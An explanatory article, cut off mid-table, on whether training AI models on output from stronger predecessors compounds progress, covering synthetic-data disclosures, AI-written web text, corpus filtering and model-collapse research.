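# Do the outputs of stronger AI models make later models stronger?

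## The claim and what would make it true

Large language models are programs that learn to produce text and computer code from very large collections of existing text and code. People wrote almost all of that material until the early 2020s. Models now write a growing share of it, and developers train new models on some of what older models wrote. One view in AI forecasting is that a stronger model writes better training material, which makes the next model stronger and its material better still. If so, AI progress would speed up even if developers kept adding computing power and new ideas at a steady rate.

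The claim is about training data, so it is narrower than the idea of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build, test and improve their own successors. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, warned in June 2026 that this process may come sooner than expected, citing faster coding, debugging and research, according to Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026). Such help can improve a model without adding to its training data. In March 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy left an AI agent to adjust the training program of a small language model for about two days. The agent found about 20 changes that together cut the time needed to match GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, from 2.02 hours to 1.80. *The low hanging fruit of AI self improvement*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, includes this among its examples of AI helping to build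 AI. It falls outside the claim discussed here because the agent changed the training program but wrote no training text.

### How developers train a model

A language model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters, which start out random. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, the developer runs the model through a collection of text and code called the training corpus. At each point the model predicts the next token, a unit of text about the length of a short word or part of one. An algorithm then adjusts the parameters slightly so that the model would assign a higher probability to the token that actually came next.

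Thomas (2026), in *How an LLM becomes more coherent as we train it*, followed this process on a small scale. He trained a model of 163 million parameters for two days on about 3.2 billion tokens of web text (roughly 12.8 GiB) and saved 57 copies of it during the run. Before any training, the model continued the phrase "Every effort moves you" with unrelated words and word fragments. The leading companies use over 3,000 times as much text. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports more than 10 trillion tokens, and Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) gives the same range for Claude Opus 5.

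A pretrained model can continue text but is not yet a useful assistant. In post-training, the developer trains it further on example answers, on people's ratings of its answers, or by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training procedure makes high-scoring behavior more likely. OpenAI uses reinforcement learning to teach its reasoning models to reason, according to its *GPT-5.6* system card. heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, an article on that year's International AI Safety Report, describes capability gains as coming increasingly from post-training. Model-written material can enter pretraining as a small part of a vast corpus, or post-training as worked examples in a much smaller and more carefully chosen set.

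Developers usually offer several models at once, from small and cheap to the strongest available. A model's capability tier is its rank among the models of its time. *LIVE* (2025) is a transcript of the August 2025 launch of GPT-5, where OpenAI presented three tiers named GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano. A presenter said that GPT-5 mini outperformed o3, until then a leading OpenAI reasoning model, on many dimensions. A lower-tier model can thus outperform an earlier top-tier model, so "a stronger model" can mean either one from a higher tier or one from a later generation. A generation here is one round of a loop in which a developer trains a model, the model produces material, and a developer trains a later model partly on that material.

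### How one model's output reaches the next

The European Union requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the template for this summary covers publicly available datasets, private datasets, material scraped from websites, user data and synthetic data. In the template, synthetic data means material that the provider used models to create for training.

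Under that heading for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, OpenAI names GPT-5.6, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 among the models that generated the synthetic data. It says specialized internal models and third-party models also contributed, mainly in domains, languages, tasks and formats where suitable data is scarce. GPT-5.5 was itself trained partly on synthetic data, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 EU AI Act Public Summary of Training Content*. GPT-6 Astra is therefore at least the second model in a chain of models trained on model output.

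Other companies do the same. Anthropic discloses that some of the synthetic data for Claude Opus 5 came from models it has not released commercially. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 lists "synthetic data generated by other models" alongside web text and purchased or public datasets. In Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report*, Google says it acquires data by crawling, licensing and generating it with models.

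Text written by models enters training data under the other headings as well as the synthetic one. OpenAI's crawler gathered web pages for GPT-6 Astra until about May 2026, well after chatbots came into wide use, and nothing in a crawled page reliably shows whether a person or a model wrote it. OpenAI and Anthropic both draw on Common Crawl, a public archive of web snapshots, and Anthropic also uses datasets from the code-hosting site GitHub. Both companies may train on customers' chats and coding sessions, subject to the users' settings, and these logs include the model's replies. Anthropic may also use data derived from its employees' work with internal-only model versions, so the output of unreleased models can enter training even when nobody set out to produce synthetic data.

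Model output reaches the training data of later models through five main channels. Crawlers collect some of it from the open web. Developers also have models rewrite or select human text. In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, to imitate the outputs of another, the teacher. A developer can also let a model attempt a problem many times and keep the attempts that pass a verifier, which is anything that accepts or rejects output before training, such as a test suite, a proof checker, a person or another model. The fifth channel is code, which overlaps with the others but has the advantage that developers can check it by running it, which they can't do with most prose.

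The amount of material that passes along each channel is mostly secret. The European template has companies report total corpus size only in broad ranges, and the two summaries include no figure for the synthetic share. The lists of generators may also be incomplete. The AI Accountability Lab, a research group in Dublin, notes in AIAL's *GPT-5.5* assessment that the models OpenAI listed for that system may not be all the models it used. The documents establish that the loop exists at the leading companies, but its size and effect have to be judged from experiments.

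### Who has made the argument

Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, put forward an early version of the claim in a July 2024 post, which Willison, a programmer who keeps a widely read blog on language models, reproduced. Karpathy argued that models are large because pretraining wastefully makes them memorize the internet, where demonstrations of thinking are mixed with a mass of facts. Developers therefore need large models first, to help recast that text into better, synthetic formats. He called this "a staircase of improvement", with each model helping to generate the data for the next. The process ends in what he called a "perfect training set", and he predicted that even a model like GPT-2, trained on it, would be strong by 2024 standards, if a little weaker at recalling facts. This prediction is about how much ability fits into a small model, and it does not require progress to accelerate.

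The essayist Gwern gave the argument a different mechanism in January 2025. In a comment quoted by Willison (2025), Gwern discussed o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before it answers. Gwern wrote that much of the point of such a model is to generate training data for its successor, and that deploying it matters less. Suppose o1 reaches the right answer after several dead ends. A developer can cut the dead ends and train the next model on the clean solution. The next model then reaches directly what o1 had to search for, and can start its own long searches from there. Gwern compared this to AlphaGo, the program that learned to beat the best human Go players and whose rating kept climbing with training. Gwern was inferring OpenAI's strategy from outside the company. The comparison also depends on having a clear win or loss, as in Go, which many tasks,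 such as summarizing a book, lack.

Seven months later, Sébastien Bubeck, who led OpenAI's work on synthetic data, made the argument at the GPT-5 launch. He said OpenAI had used o3 to write a "high-quality synthetic curriculum" to teach the new model complex topics in a way that "the raw web simply never could". He stressed that the advance lay in the kind of data and that the aim was not just to have more of it. He added that the interaction between generations of models "foreshadows a recursive self-improvement loop", in which each generation increasingly helps to improve and generate the training data for the next.

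Bubeck's statement is good evidence that a leading developer used the method on its main product, but weak evidence of how well the method worked. *LIVE* also reports that GPT-5 scored 74.9% on SWE-bench, a test built from real software problems, compared with 69.1% for o3. However, GPT-5 differed from o3 in much besides the curriculum. The presenters did not compare GPT-5 with a version trained without the curriculum, or o3 with a weaker generator.

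The YouTube host Matthew Berman put the main objection to Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, in *Mark Chen* (2025), an interview published the day GPT-5 launched. Berman said that some people in the industry believe a model trained on its predecessors' output can be only marginally better than they were. Chen replied that synthetic data can be of higher quality and can do more than broaden or deepen surface knowledge. He said the work was unfinished, but that OpenAI had seen "enough signs of life" to use some of it in GPT-5. He did not disclose the proportion of synthetic to human data, but said it was growing. He named code as one area of emphasis and said he knew of no area where the method had fallen short. Chen's answers do not address the objection, which is about the size of the gain.

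### Three claims that are easy to run together

The modest claim is that model output is useful training data. This can be true for reasons unrelated to the strength of the model that generated it. Extra text of decent quality helps when a language has few web pages, and removing junk improves a corpus. *The low hanging fruit of AI self improvement* notes that much of data cleaning is simple enough for small models. In those cases, a developer who switched to the strongest model available would pay more for little or no improvement.

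A further claim is that output from a stronger model is more useful for training than output from a weaker one. The clean test is to train identical students on equal amounts of data for the same tasks, changing only the model that generates the data. A stronger model makes fewer mistakes and solves problems that a weaker one cannot, so it can supply examples that would otherwise be missing. But on problems that both can solve, filtering their outputs with a verifier may leave little difference between them, since a correct proof is correct whichever model found it.

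The claim that matters for forecasts is that the advantage accumulates over generations. It can be false even if the other two claims are true. Suppose a strong model turns untidy web pages into clear explanations, and its successor learns a good deal more from them. The successor may write even clearer explanations, but there is less left to tidy, so the second improvement is smaller. Later models can also get worse by losing variety and accuracy, which is known as model collapse. In his remarks, Bubeck directly supports the modest claim and forecasts that the advantage will accumulate, but he does not address the comparison between generators.

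### A recurrence for the third claim

A small piece of arithmetic, with invented numbers, shows what accumulation would require. Place models on a fixed scale of capability points. A model's score is a base, which depends on compute, algorithms and human data, plus *r* times the score of the earlier model that wrote its synthetic data. Let the base rise by *b* points each generation. Subtracting one generation's equation from the next one's gives:

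gain in the next generation = *b* + *r* × gain in this one

Here *r* is the carry-over rate, the share of one generation's gain that carries over to the next as extra gain through training data. A developer could measure it by replacing the generator with one that is 10 points stronger and changing nothing else. If the successor is 3 points stronger as a result, *r* is 0.3.

The three claims differ in what they require of *r*. The modest claim puts no constraint on it, because model output that helps equally whichever model wrote it raises the score once and adds nothing to later gains. The claim about stronger generators requires *r* to be above zero. Accumulation in the sense that forecasters care about requires *r* to be at least 1. With *b* = 10 and a first gain of 10, the gains are as follows:

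| Carry-over rate *r* | Gen. 1 | Gen. 2 | Gen. 3 | Gen. 4 | Later generations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | 10 | 7 | 7.9 | 7.6 | settle near 7.7 |
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | stay at 10 |
| 0.3 | 10 | 13 | 13.9 | 14.2 | level off near 14.3 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 19 | 27.1 | 34.4 | level off near 100 |
| 1 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | rise by 10 each time |
| 1.1 | 10 | 21 | 33.1 | 46.4 | rise by ever larger steps |

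For any rate between 0 and 1, the gains approach *b* / (1 − *r*). A rate of 0.3 makes progress per generation about 43% faster than it would otherwise be, which is a substantial benefit, but the pace then levels off. Only a rate of 1 or more produces lasting acceleration from data alone, and a negative rate slows progress. The rows for 0.9 and 1.1 both show gains rising steeply through the first four generations, although only at 1.1 does the acceleration last. An observer therefore could not tell from a few years of quickening progress which of the two rates applied.

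Progress can accelerate for other reasons too. *b* grows if developers spend more on compute on each generation, or if AI agents speed up the research, as in Karpathy's experiment. Shorter gaps between generations raise the pace per year even when *r* is zero. Any estimate of *r* is also uncertain because ten points near the top of a benchmark may represent more ability than ten near the bottom.

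Each channel has its own value of *r*, and these rates add up only if the channels teach different things. Solutions that a proof checker has accepted may pass on much of a generator's advantage, while ordinary web pages pass on almost none. The rate may also change over time. *The low hanging fruit of AI self improvement* describes AI's help in building AI as a set of S-shaped curves. At the bottom of each curve, the models are too weak to contribute much, and at the top, further improvements are hard to find. In between, a unit of added intelligence yields more than one unit in return, which the post calls "super-critical". The curves are broader than *r* because they cover bug fixing and chip design as well as data, but the threshold is the same.

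If *r* follows such a curve, it may not stay above 1. For example, if *r* is 1.1 for three generations, with gains of 10, 21 and 33.1, and then falls to 0.3, the next two gains are 19.9 and 16.0, and later gains keep falling toward 14.3. The models keep their earlier gains and continue to improve, but their progress no longer accelerates.

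## AI-written text on the open web and its effect on models trained on it

Model output can reach later models through the open web without any developer arranging it. For example, a shop owner publishes a product description written by a chatbot, a crawler copies the page, and months later the text may be in a training corpus. A stronger model can strengthen later ones this way only if models write a good deal of the web, their text remains after the crawled pages are cleaned, and what later models learn from that text depends on which model wrote it.

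### How much of the crawlable web models write

In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) sampled 5.1 million pages from 71 Common Crawl snapshots between January 2019 and August 2026. They excluded pages with fewer than 500 characters of main text, and counted a page as AI-generated if a model had written or edited its text.

Programs that detect AI text make mistakes in both directions, so the share of pages they flag differs from the share that models wrote. The two are related as follows:

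share flagged = AI share × detection rate + human share × false alarm rate

If a detector catches 70% of AI-written pages and wrongly flags 5% of human-written ones, then 24% of pages are AI-written when it flags 20.6% of all pages, and none are when it flags 5%.

To use this relation, Visokay and colleagues needed a detector's false-alarm rate and its detection rate. They measured false alarms on the 30 crawls from before 2022, when so little model-written text was online that nearly every flag had to be a mistake. Their main detector, an open version of a commercial product called Pangram, flagged 4.5% of the English-only pages in those crawls and 28.5% of the bilingual ones. They measured the detection rate on texts of known origin, where the detector caught about 72% of fully AI-written English texts but only 36% of those in other languages. They then used a statistical model to estimate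 the AI share for each combination of language, page length, type of web address and position in the web's network of links, and weighted these groups by their size in the whole crawl.

By August 2026, about 24% of pages contained AI-written or AI-edited text, with a 95% credible interval of 22.9% to 24.4%. The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between February 2023 and January 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that. It also varied a great deal from one part of the web to another:

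| Pages in August 2026 | Share with AI-written or AI-edited text |
|---|---|
| On the most central sites | 11.6% |
| On the least central sites | 27.5% |
| In English only | 32.8% |
| With no English | 17.0% |
| On .com addresses | 29.5% |
| On .edu addresses | 6.1% |
| On .gov addresses | 5.8% |

A site is central here if many other well-linked sites link to it. The top of the six groups consists of several hundred sites, including those of the Internet Archive, WordPress.org and the European Union. Sites of small businesses and local organizations, along with personal sites, make up the bottom two groups, which hold 70.5% of the pages and account for 78.8% of the growth since the end of 2021.

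The estimate is less certain than its narrow interval suggests. Visokay and colleagues ran a second detector, Binoculars, on the English pages, but in their fitted model it does little better than chance on real web pages, so the estimate depends mostly on one detector. They also calibrated the detection rate on text from models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, and let that rate change only once, after 2021. If prose from newer models is harder to detect, the true share in 2026 is higher than 24%, and if it is easier to detect, part of the recent acceleration reflects better detection rather than more AI text.

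*DeGenTWeb* (He and Govindan, 2026) reports a figure of similar size using a different method. It classifies whole sites by pooling detector scores from 15 pages on each, which averages out many single-page errors. Of the sites sampled from Common Crawl between January and July 2026, 20.9% consisted mostly of machine-written text, compared with 2.0% in late 2022. In tests on sites of known origin, the method wrongly flagged 0.12% of human sites and missed around 2% of AI sites. He and Govindan call the 20.9% figure a lower bound because the free detectors they used miss text from the newest models.

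Both estimates cover all the pages a crawler finds, including those that have not changed for years. *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* instead covers newly archived pages, where detected AI use rose substantially between 2022 and mid-2025. Visokay and colleagues also cite an analysis by the firm Graphite, in which the AI share of newly published English articles leveled off from early 2025 to early 2026. After such a plateau, the AI share of all pages can keep rising as new pages accumulate, but its growth should slow. Visokay and colleagues found that its growth was accelerating. The two results may differ because articles are not typical of web pages.

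The share of tokens written by AI is what matters for training, and page counts don't measure it because AI pages may be longer or shorter than human ones. The share also depends on which crawls a developer uses. An English corpus built from the August 2026 crawl alone would start with AI text on about a third of its pages. But developers usually pool many years of crawls. Linear interpolation between the growth rates above gives an average of only about 6% of pages for a corpus that draws equally on every crawl since January 2019.

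### What the filters let through

Developers discard most of the web text they crawl before training models on it. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets, describes this process in *FineWeb*, a 2024 account of its public corpus of the same name. The company started with 96 crawls, the latest of which held 2.7 billion pages. Software extracted the main text of each page and dropped menus and other boilerplate. Basic filters left roughly 36 trillion tokens, and removing near-duplicates within each crawl reduced these to 20 trillion. Further rules, based on statistics such as the share of repeated lines, cut the total to 15 trillion.

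Hugging Face chose these rules by experiment. To test a rule, it trained two small models, identical except that the data for one had also been filtered with that rule, and compared their benchmark scores. According to the accompanying paper, *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024), it selected the final handful from more than fifty candidates. *Olmo 3* (2025), which documents a more recent open model, lists similar steps: a blacklist of web addresses, limits on length, checks for odd symbols and repetition, a language filter and a quality classifier.

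None of these steps tests whether a person wrote the text or whether it is true. In an extreme case, website owners who resent AI crawlers serve them an endless maze of machine-generated nonsense. In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) searched more than 443 million FineWeb documents for pages from one such maze and found one. A simple program that strings words together had generated the page, which included a phrase about "the Red Sox against the Dutch". FineWeb's language filter had scored it as English with 0.985 confidence. The Common Crawl crawls they searched contained 36 pages from the maze, so the filters had removed nearly all of them.

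Fluent text passes through filters more easily. Zhang and colleagues also collected documents from a service that deliberately generates plausible text containing errors, and found at least one error in 69.6% of those they checked by hand. They ran the documents through rebuilt versions of three public filtering pipelines. The FineWeb version kept 13.0% of them, compared with 8.7% of ordinary crawled pages, many of which it rejected for not being in English. The strictest pipeline kept only 0.1% of the documents, but also only 0.2% of the ordinary crawl. The pipelines rejected the service's documents because of their format, never because of their errors.

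The output of a modern chatbot is at least as fluent, so filters of this kind probably remove little of it for being machine-written. He and Govindan's results support this. Before classifying a site, they discarded pages that failed a filter designed for cleaning training data, along with very short and mostly duplicated pages. This left only 20.7% of the pages they had sampled from recent crawls, yet a fifth of the sites they could classify were still full of AI text. A developer could screen a corpus with a commercial detector instead, but He and Govindan estimate that this would cost more than 300 times as much as using the free ones.

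### What the text does to a model trained on it

The largest direct experiment dates from 2024. Hugging Face had noticed that some crawls made much better training data than others. For each of the 96 crawls, its staff trained two models of 1.8 billion parameters, each on a different random sample of 27 billion tokens, and averaged the pair's benchmark scores. Training the 192 models took over 60,000 hours of computing on high-end chips.

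The latest web crawls did well as training data, and Hugging Face wondered whether text from chatbots was part of the reason. Because no detector was reliable enough, it counted seven words and phrases that ChatGPT uses often, including "delve" and "rich tapestry". Their frequency stayed roughly constant until early 2023 and then rose steeply. Hugging Face could not conclude from this that AI text had improved the recent crawls, but the text did not seem to have done drastic harm. It added that this might not hold for much larger training runs.

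To isolate the effect of AI text, Barbaro, Dyka and Palumbo compared training on three versions of FineWeb: the full dataset, the dataset without the text that a detector from UncovAI had identified as machine-made, and the dataset without part of its human text. The third version helps to separate the effect of AI text from that of having less text to learn from. The AI text seemed to make the models worse, and a model trained on a smaller amount of purely human text did better.

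These two results conflict less than they seem to. AI text can be worse than human text without doing drastic harm, especially when there is little of it. Most of the 96 crawls predate ChatGPT, and Visokay and colleagues estimated that only 7.0% of .com pages were AI-written in early 2024. At that level, even worthless text would mostly just reduce the amount of useful data slightly.

The experiments also differ in what they hold constant. Hugging Face compared whole crawls, whose quality varied for reasons it could not find. If the human pages in the latest crawls happened to be unusually good, they could have masked some damage from the AI pages. Barbaro and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing versions of one corpus, but their result depends on the detector. If models wrote 3% of the documents in a corpus, about seven in ten of those removed by the imaginary detector from earlier,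 which catches 70% of AI text and wrongly flags 5% of human text, would be human. In Visokay and colleagues' early crawls, false alarms clustered on particular sites, which suggests that repetitive page templates triggered them. Deleting such pages could improve a corpus even if AI text were harmless. A more accurate detector would reduce this problem.

Model size is another possible reason for the disagreement. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) added junk to a small sample of Common Crawl, either random strings of letters or real documents with their words shuffled. A model with 15 million parameters got worse and did not recover with longer training. A model with 330 million parameters made up most of the difference, and with enough training it did better with most of the shuffled mixtures than without them. Shuffled documents still carry information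 because words like "France" and "Paris" still appear together. In the same study, sufficiently large and long-trained models learned more from unfiltered web text than from any of five filtered versions. Harm seen in the small models that researchers can afford to train may therefore disappear in larger ones.

The crawls that Mohri and colleagues used predate 2023 and contain almost no AI text, so their finding doesn't show that large models can absorb any amount of it. They also say that false statements that look just like high-quality text are an exception to their finding and could do real harm. They found little of this in Common Crawl, but the description fits what a chatbot produces when it makes something up.

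More recent tests use AI text on purpose, and their results are mildly reassuring. *SynthSentry* (Myakala, Namburi and colleagues, 2026) found no loss of accuracy from AI text in a small fine-tuning experiment, but it did find a risk in removing more text than was actually machine-written. For *One Model Is Not a Crowd* (Tripto, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), 35 models wrote YouTube comments, a kind of short text that the web surveys leave out. The comments fared well under the filters used for pretraining data and were useful for fine-tuning, particularly where data was scarce. They were still less varied than human comments, which might matter little in a single round of training but more over many, as model collapse arises through repeated rounds.

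The available evidence suggests that the effect of AI-written web text on models trained on it is somewhere between slightly harmful and slightly helpful. This evidence comes mainly from experiments with small models and with web text in which AI pages were a small minority. None of the experiments compared large models trained on the 2026 web with and without its AI text.

### Whether it matters which model wrote the page

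Even if AI text on the web helps later models, text from a stronger model may help no more than text from a weaker one. None of the surveys identifies which models wrote the pages they count. He and Govindan's findings suggest that cheap models may write many of them. AI-dominated sites sell goods or services more often than other sites do, and they appear to earn their money from one-off visits. Many of them share an owner. Someone who runs dozens of such sites needs text that brings in visitors from search engines, and has little reason to pay extra for the best model.

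The case is not conclusive, because good models are cheap too. On a budget of $300, He and Govindan used eight models, ranging from GPT-3.5 Turbo to Claude Sonnet 4.6, to rewrite the pages of 1,172 test sites for less than two cents a page. At such prices, a person who already subscribes to a strong model may well use it for everything.

Older AI text further dilutes the influence of the strongest models. A page that GPT-3.5 wrote in 2023 still turns up in a 2026 crawl if its owner has left it online. If, to use invented numbers, AI text made up a quarter of a corpus and the current top model wrote a tenth of that, making that model stronger would change only 2.5% of the corpus. For the carry-over rate *r* to reach 0.3 through this channel, that 2.5% would have to pass on 30% of the top model's improvement. Nothing in the experiments suggests an effect that large.

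Two better arguments support a positive rate. The first is that cheap models also improve, so over several generations nearly all new AI text on the web gets better, whichever tier it comes from. The second is that people choose what to publish. An engineer who works through a hard problem with a top model and posts the solution has checked it to some degree, and a few thousand pages like that could be more useful for training than millions of product descriptions. This second argument is strongest where somebody checks the text, but the growth in AI text has come mostly from small sites with no editors. The filters described above would not make up for this, because they pass a well-written wrong solution as readily as a well-written right one.

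Variety may depend more on the mix of models than on their strength. When Tripto and colleagues combined several companies' models and gave them different aspects of a video to comment on, the results came closer to the human range than a single model's output did. The web has a similar mixture of authors by default. If one model became so good that everyone used it, web pages might become more accurate but also more alike.

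### What people stop publishing

AI can also reduce how much people write on the web. Someone who would once have posted a programming question on a public site can now ask a chatbot, so neither the question nor the answer reaches a crawler, and only the company that runs the chatbot has the conversation. The surveys above cannot show how common this is, because AI's share of the web rises both when models write more and when people write less. The loss would be most serious for new subjects, such as a programming tool released last month, because there are no older pages about them for models to learn from.

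Human text can also disappear from crawls while people keep writing it. Zhang and colleagues cite an earlier finding about C4, an older public corpus: over 28% of its most important and actively maintained sources became fully closed to AI crawlers between 2023 and 2024. By July 2025, more than a million customers of Cloudflare, a company that carries traffic for websites, had chosen to block AI crawlers. Owners of sites with original material have more to protect than owners of sites made of generated text, so blocking may remove good human pages first.

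In the recurrence from the previous section, fewer human pages reduce *b*, the part of each generation's progress that does not depend on model output. A stronger generator can make up for some of this loss by producing good explanations of what is already known, but it can't provide the results of trying a new tool unless it has tried the tool itself.

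## What happens when models are trained on model output again and again

A modest amount of AI text in a corpus seems to do little harm in a single round of training. But over many rounds, small losses may add up until the models become useless, which is called model collapse. If collapse were unavoidable, training on the text of stronger models could not keep making later models stronger.

### How rare things disappear

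*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024), the *Nature* paper that made the worry widely known, traced collapse to three kinds of error. The main one arises because every training set is finite. Suppose one sentence in 1,000 contains a certain regional word, and a model has learned this rate exactly. A developer draws 1,000 sentences from the model to train the next one. The chance that none of them contains the word is 0.999^1,000, or about 37%. If none does, a model that only counts words would give the word a probability of zero. The word could never return, because every later training set would come from a model that never produces it.

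If the word happens to turn up three times instead, the next model learns a rate of 3 in 1,000, and nothing pulls that rate back toward the true one. Every item's rate drifts in this way, and any rate that reaches zero stays there. Shumailov and colleagues showed that in this simple setting the process always ends with a single item repeated forever. The chance that a given item is the one left equals its share of the original data.

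The other two kinds of error arise even with unlimited data. A model may be too simple for what it has to learn. For example, a single bell curve fitted to data with two peaks produces many values in the gap between them, where the data had few. The training procedure may also fail to find the best fit the model allows. Both errors can add false patterns as well as remove real ones, and the next model learns the false patterns too.

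Shumailov and colleagues call the loss of rare cases "early collapse". In "late collapse", the output barely resembles the original data and often has much less variety.

### A bell curve fitted to its own samples

A bell curve is the simplest case that shows how fast the loss happens. We can draw *n* samples from it and fit a new curve by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the mean and variance that make those samples most probable. We can then draw *n* samples from the new curve, fit again, and repeat.

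The fitted variance is the average squared distance of the samples from their own mean. That mean lies in the middle of whichever samples came up, so the distances from it are on average slightly shorter than the distances from the true mean. The expected variance of the fitted curve is therefore (1 − 1/*n*) times the variance of the curve before it, and after *t* rounds:

expected variance = (1 − 1/*n*)^*t* × original variance

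| Samples per round | Variance left after 10 rounds | After 100 rounds | After 1,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 35% | 0.003% | almost none |
| 100 | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 1,000 | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 10,000 | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

Most of the variance is lost after about *n* generations, where *n* is the number of samples used to train each generation, so ten times as many samples make the process ten times slower. A corpus of trillions of tokens should therefore preserve common features of language for far more generations than anyone will train. An obscure fact could disappear much sooner, because its effective sample is only the handful of pages that mention it.

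The percentages in the table are averages over many repetitions, and a typical run keeps less of its variance. With 100 samples per round, half of all runs have less than about 13% of their original variance left after 100 rounds. The average is higher because a few runs keep much more. The center of the curve also drifts, and by round 100 its expected squared distance from its starting point is 63% of the original variance, equal to the average loss of variance.

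Shumailov and colleagues' theorem uses a slightly different estimate of the variance, which divides by *n* − 1 and so removes the average shrinkage. The variance still falls to zero in the long run. A 10% fall followed by a 10% rise leaves 99% of the starting value, so random percentage changes shrink the variance in a typical run even when the average over all runs stays constant.

### The experiment behind the worry

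Shumailov and colleagues also tested a language model, Meta's OPT-125m, which has 125 million parameters. They first fine-tuned it, or trained it further, on a collection of Wikipedia articles, which cut its perplexity from 115 to 34. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts a text. A perplexity of 34 means that the model's predictions of the next token are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among 34 equally likely tokens.

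The team then divided the articles into blocks of 64 tokens and had the model write the next 64 tokens after each block. They fine-tuned the next model on this generated text, which was as large as the original dataset, and repeated the process with each new model. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the first model continued with a muddled paragraph about architecture. The fifth generation produced a list of languages, and the ninth produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colors.

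The average decline was milder than in these examples. *Position* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) reports that in an earlier version of the study, the models' perplexity rose, fell back and settled 12.5% to 50% above the first model's. When Shumailov and colleagues mixed a random 10% of the original data into each round, the models got only slightly worse. They generated text with beam search, which probably sped up the loss of variety because it looks for the most probable continuation and so disfavors rare phrasing even before any retraining.

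*Break Step* (Liu and Han, 2026) found that software had exaggerated the speed of collapse in some other experiments. A program that generates text usually picks each token using random numbers derived from a starting number called a seed. If a researcher gives one seed to a whole batch in vLLM, a widely used program, every text in the batch gets the same random numbers. Reusing the seed in the next generation repeats them. The random numbers then favor the same tokens in text after text, training makes those tokens more probable, and the next model picks them even more often.

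Liu and Han retrained a model with 1.6 billion parameters on its own output for three generations. When they reused the same random seed each generation, the share of four-word sequences that were unique fell from 98% to 15%. It was 95% when they changed the seed each generation, and above 99% when every text had its own seed. They also found the same seed reuse in the code of a peer-reviewed study of model collapse. Even with separate seeds, three of the eight models they tested became incoherent within three generations, while the other five drifted slowly. The seed problem does not explain the result in *Nature*, because that study used beam search, which uses no random numbers.

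### Replacing old data or adding to it

In the main version of the *Nature* experiment, each round of model output replaced the data before it. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) argued in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* that this is unrealistic, because old text stays available when new text appears. They first trained models with 9 million to 125 million parameters on 470 million tokens of simple children's stories. In each later round, the latest model wrote a dataset of the same size, and they trained a new model from scratch on either that dataset alone or all the datasets so far.

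Models trained on replaced data got steadily worse at predicting the original stories. Models trained on accumulated data did as well as the first model or better. The accumulated datasets were also larger, so the team ran a control in which the replaced dataset grew at the same rate. The control models still got worse, though more slowly.

The mathematics is clearest for linear regression, which predicts an output as a weighted sum of *d* inputs. The first model learns its weights from *T* real examples whose outputs contain random noise with variance σ². It then produces outputs for the same inputs, with new noise, and the next model learns from those. If *E* is the first model's expected error, the error of model *k* is:

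*E* = σ²*d* / (*T* − *d* − 1)

with replaced data: *E* × *k*

with accumulated data: *E* × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/*k*²), which is always less than *E* × π²/6, or about 1.64*E*

After 100 models, the error is 100 times the first model's if each new batch of data replaces the last, but only 1.63 times if the batches accumulate. When the data is replaced, all of one model's error carries over to the next, which adds its own. Accumulating the data dilutes each new batch. The tenth batch, for example, is only a tenth of the data, so its noise shifts the result a tenth as far as it would if it were all the data, and adds a hundredth as much squared error.

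When Gerstgrasser and colleagues repeated the test with images of faces, the error kept rising slowly even with accumulated data, and minor details such as glasses disappeared.

Another objection is that training on a corpus that keeps growing takes more and more computing power. In *Collapse or Thrive?*, Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) therefore let the data accumulate but trained each model on a random sample of fixed size. As the pool fills with model output, that sample contains less and less real data. These models did worse than those trained on all the accumulated data, but better than those whose training data was replaced each round. In most cases, their error rose slowly and then leveled off.

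Kazdan and colleagues also calculated that under full accumulation, with 100 samples per round, the bell curve's expected variance never falls below 98.4% of the original. With replacement, the figure was 37% after 100 rounds, as shown in the table above.

In a single round of training, whether synthetic data helped depended on how much real data there was. When Kazdan and colleagues fine-tuned a 2-billion-parameter Google model on 1,024 or fewer real examples, adding about 1,000 synthetic ones helped. With more real examples, adding synthetic ones almost always made the model worse at predicting real answers.

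Researchers disagree partly about what "collapse" means. Schaeffer and colleagues counted eight definitions across 28 papers. In one case they describe, an image generator's error doubled by the fifth round and then stopped rising. The researchers who ran the experiment called this collapse because the model had got worse. Gerstgrasser and colleagues cited the same result as evidence that accumulation prevents collapse, because the error had stopped growing. This loop did not destroy the model, but it did not improve it either, and both facts matter for forecasting AI progress.

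### Why fresh human text matters

Avoiding collapse is a low bar for a process that is supposed to make models stronger. Bakshi and Chakraborty (2026), in *From Collapse to Improvement*, asked when repeated training makes a model better than the first one. Their model of language is very simple: it learns the probability of each possible next token in a given context by counting. In every round, a share α of the training data is new human text, and the latest model writes the rest. They proved that the expected squared error follows this rule:

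error in round *t* = (*n*₀ / *n*ₜ) × first model's error + ((*n*ₜ − 1) / *n*ₜ) × (1 − α)² × error in round *t* − 1

Here *n*₀ and *n*ₜ are the numbers of training examples in the first round and in round *t*. The first term is new error caused by training on a finite sample, and the second is error carried over from the model that generated the synthetic data.

If every round has 1,000 examples, the long-run error depends on the human share as follows:

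| New human text in each round | Long-run error, relative to the first model |
|---|---|
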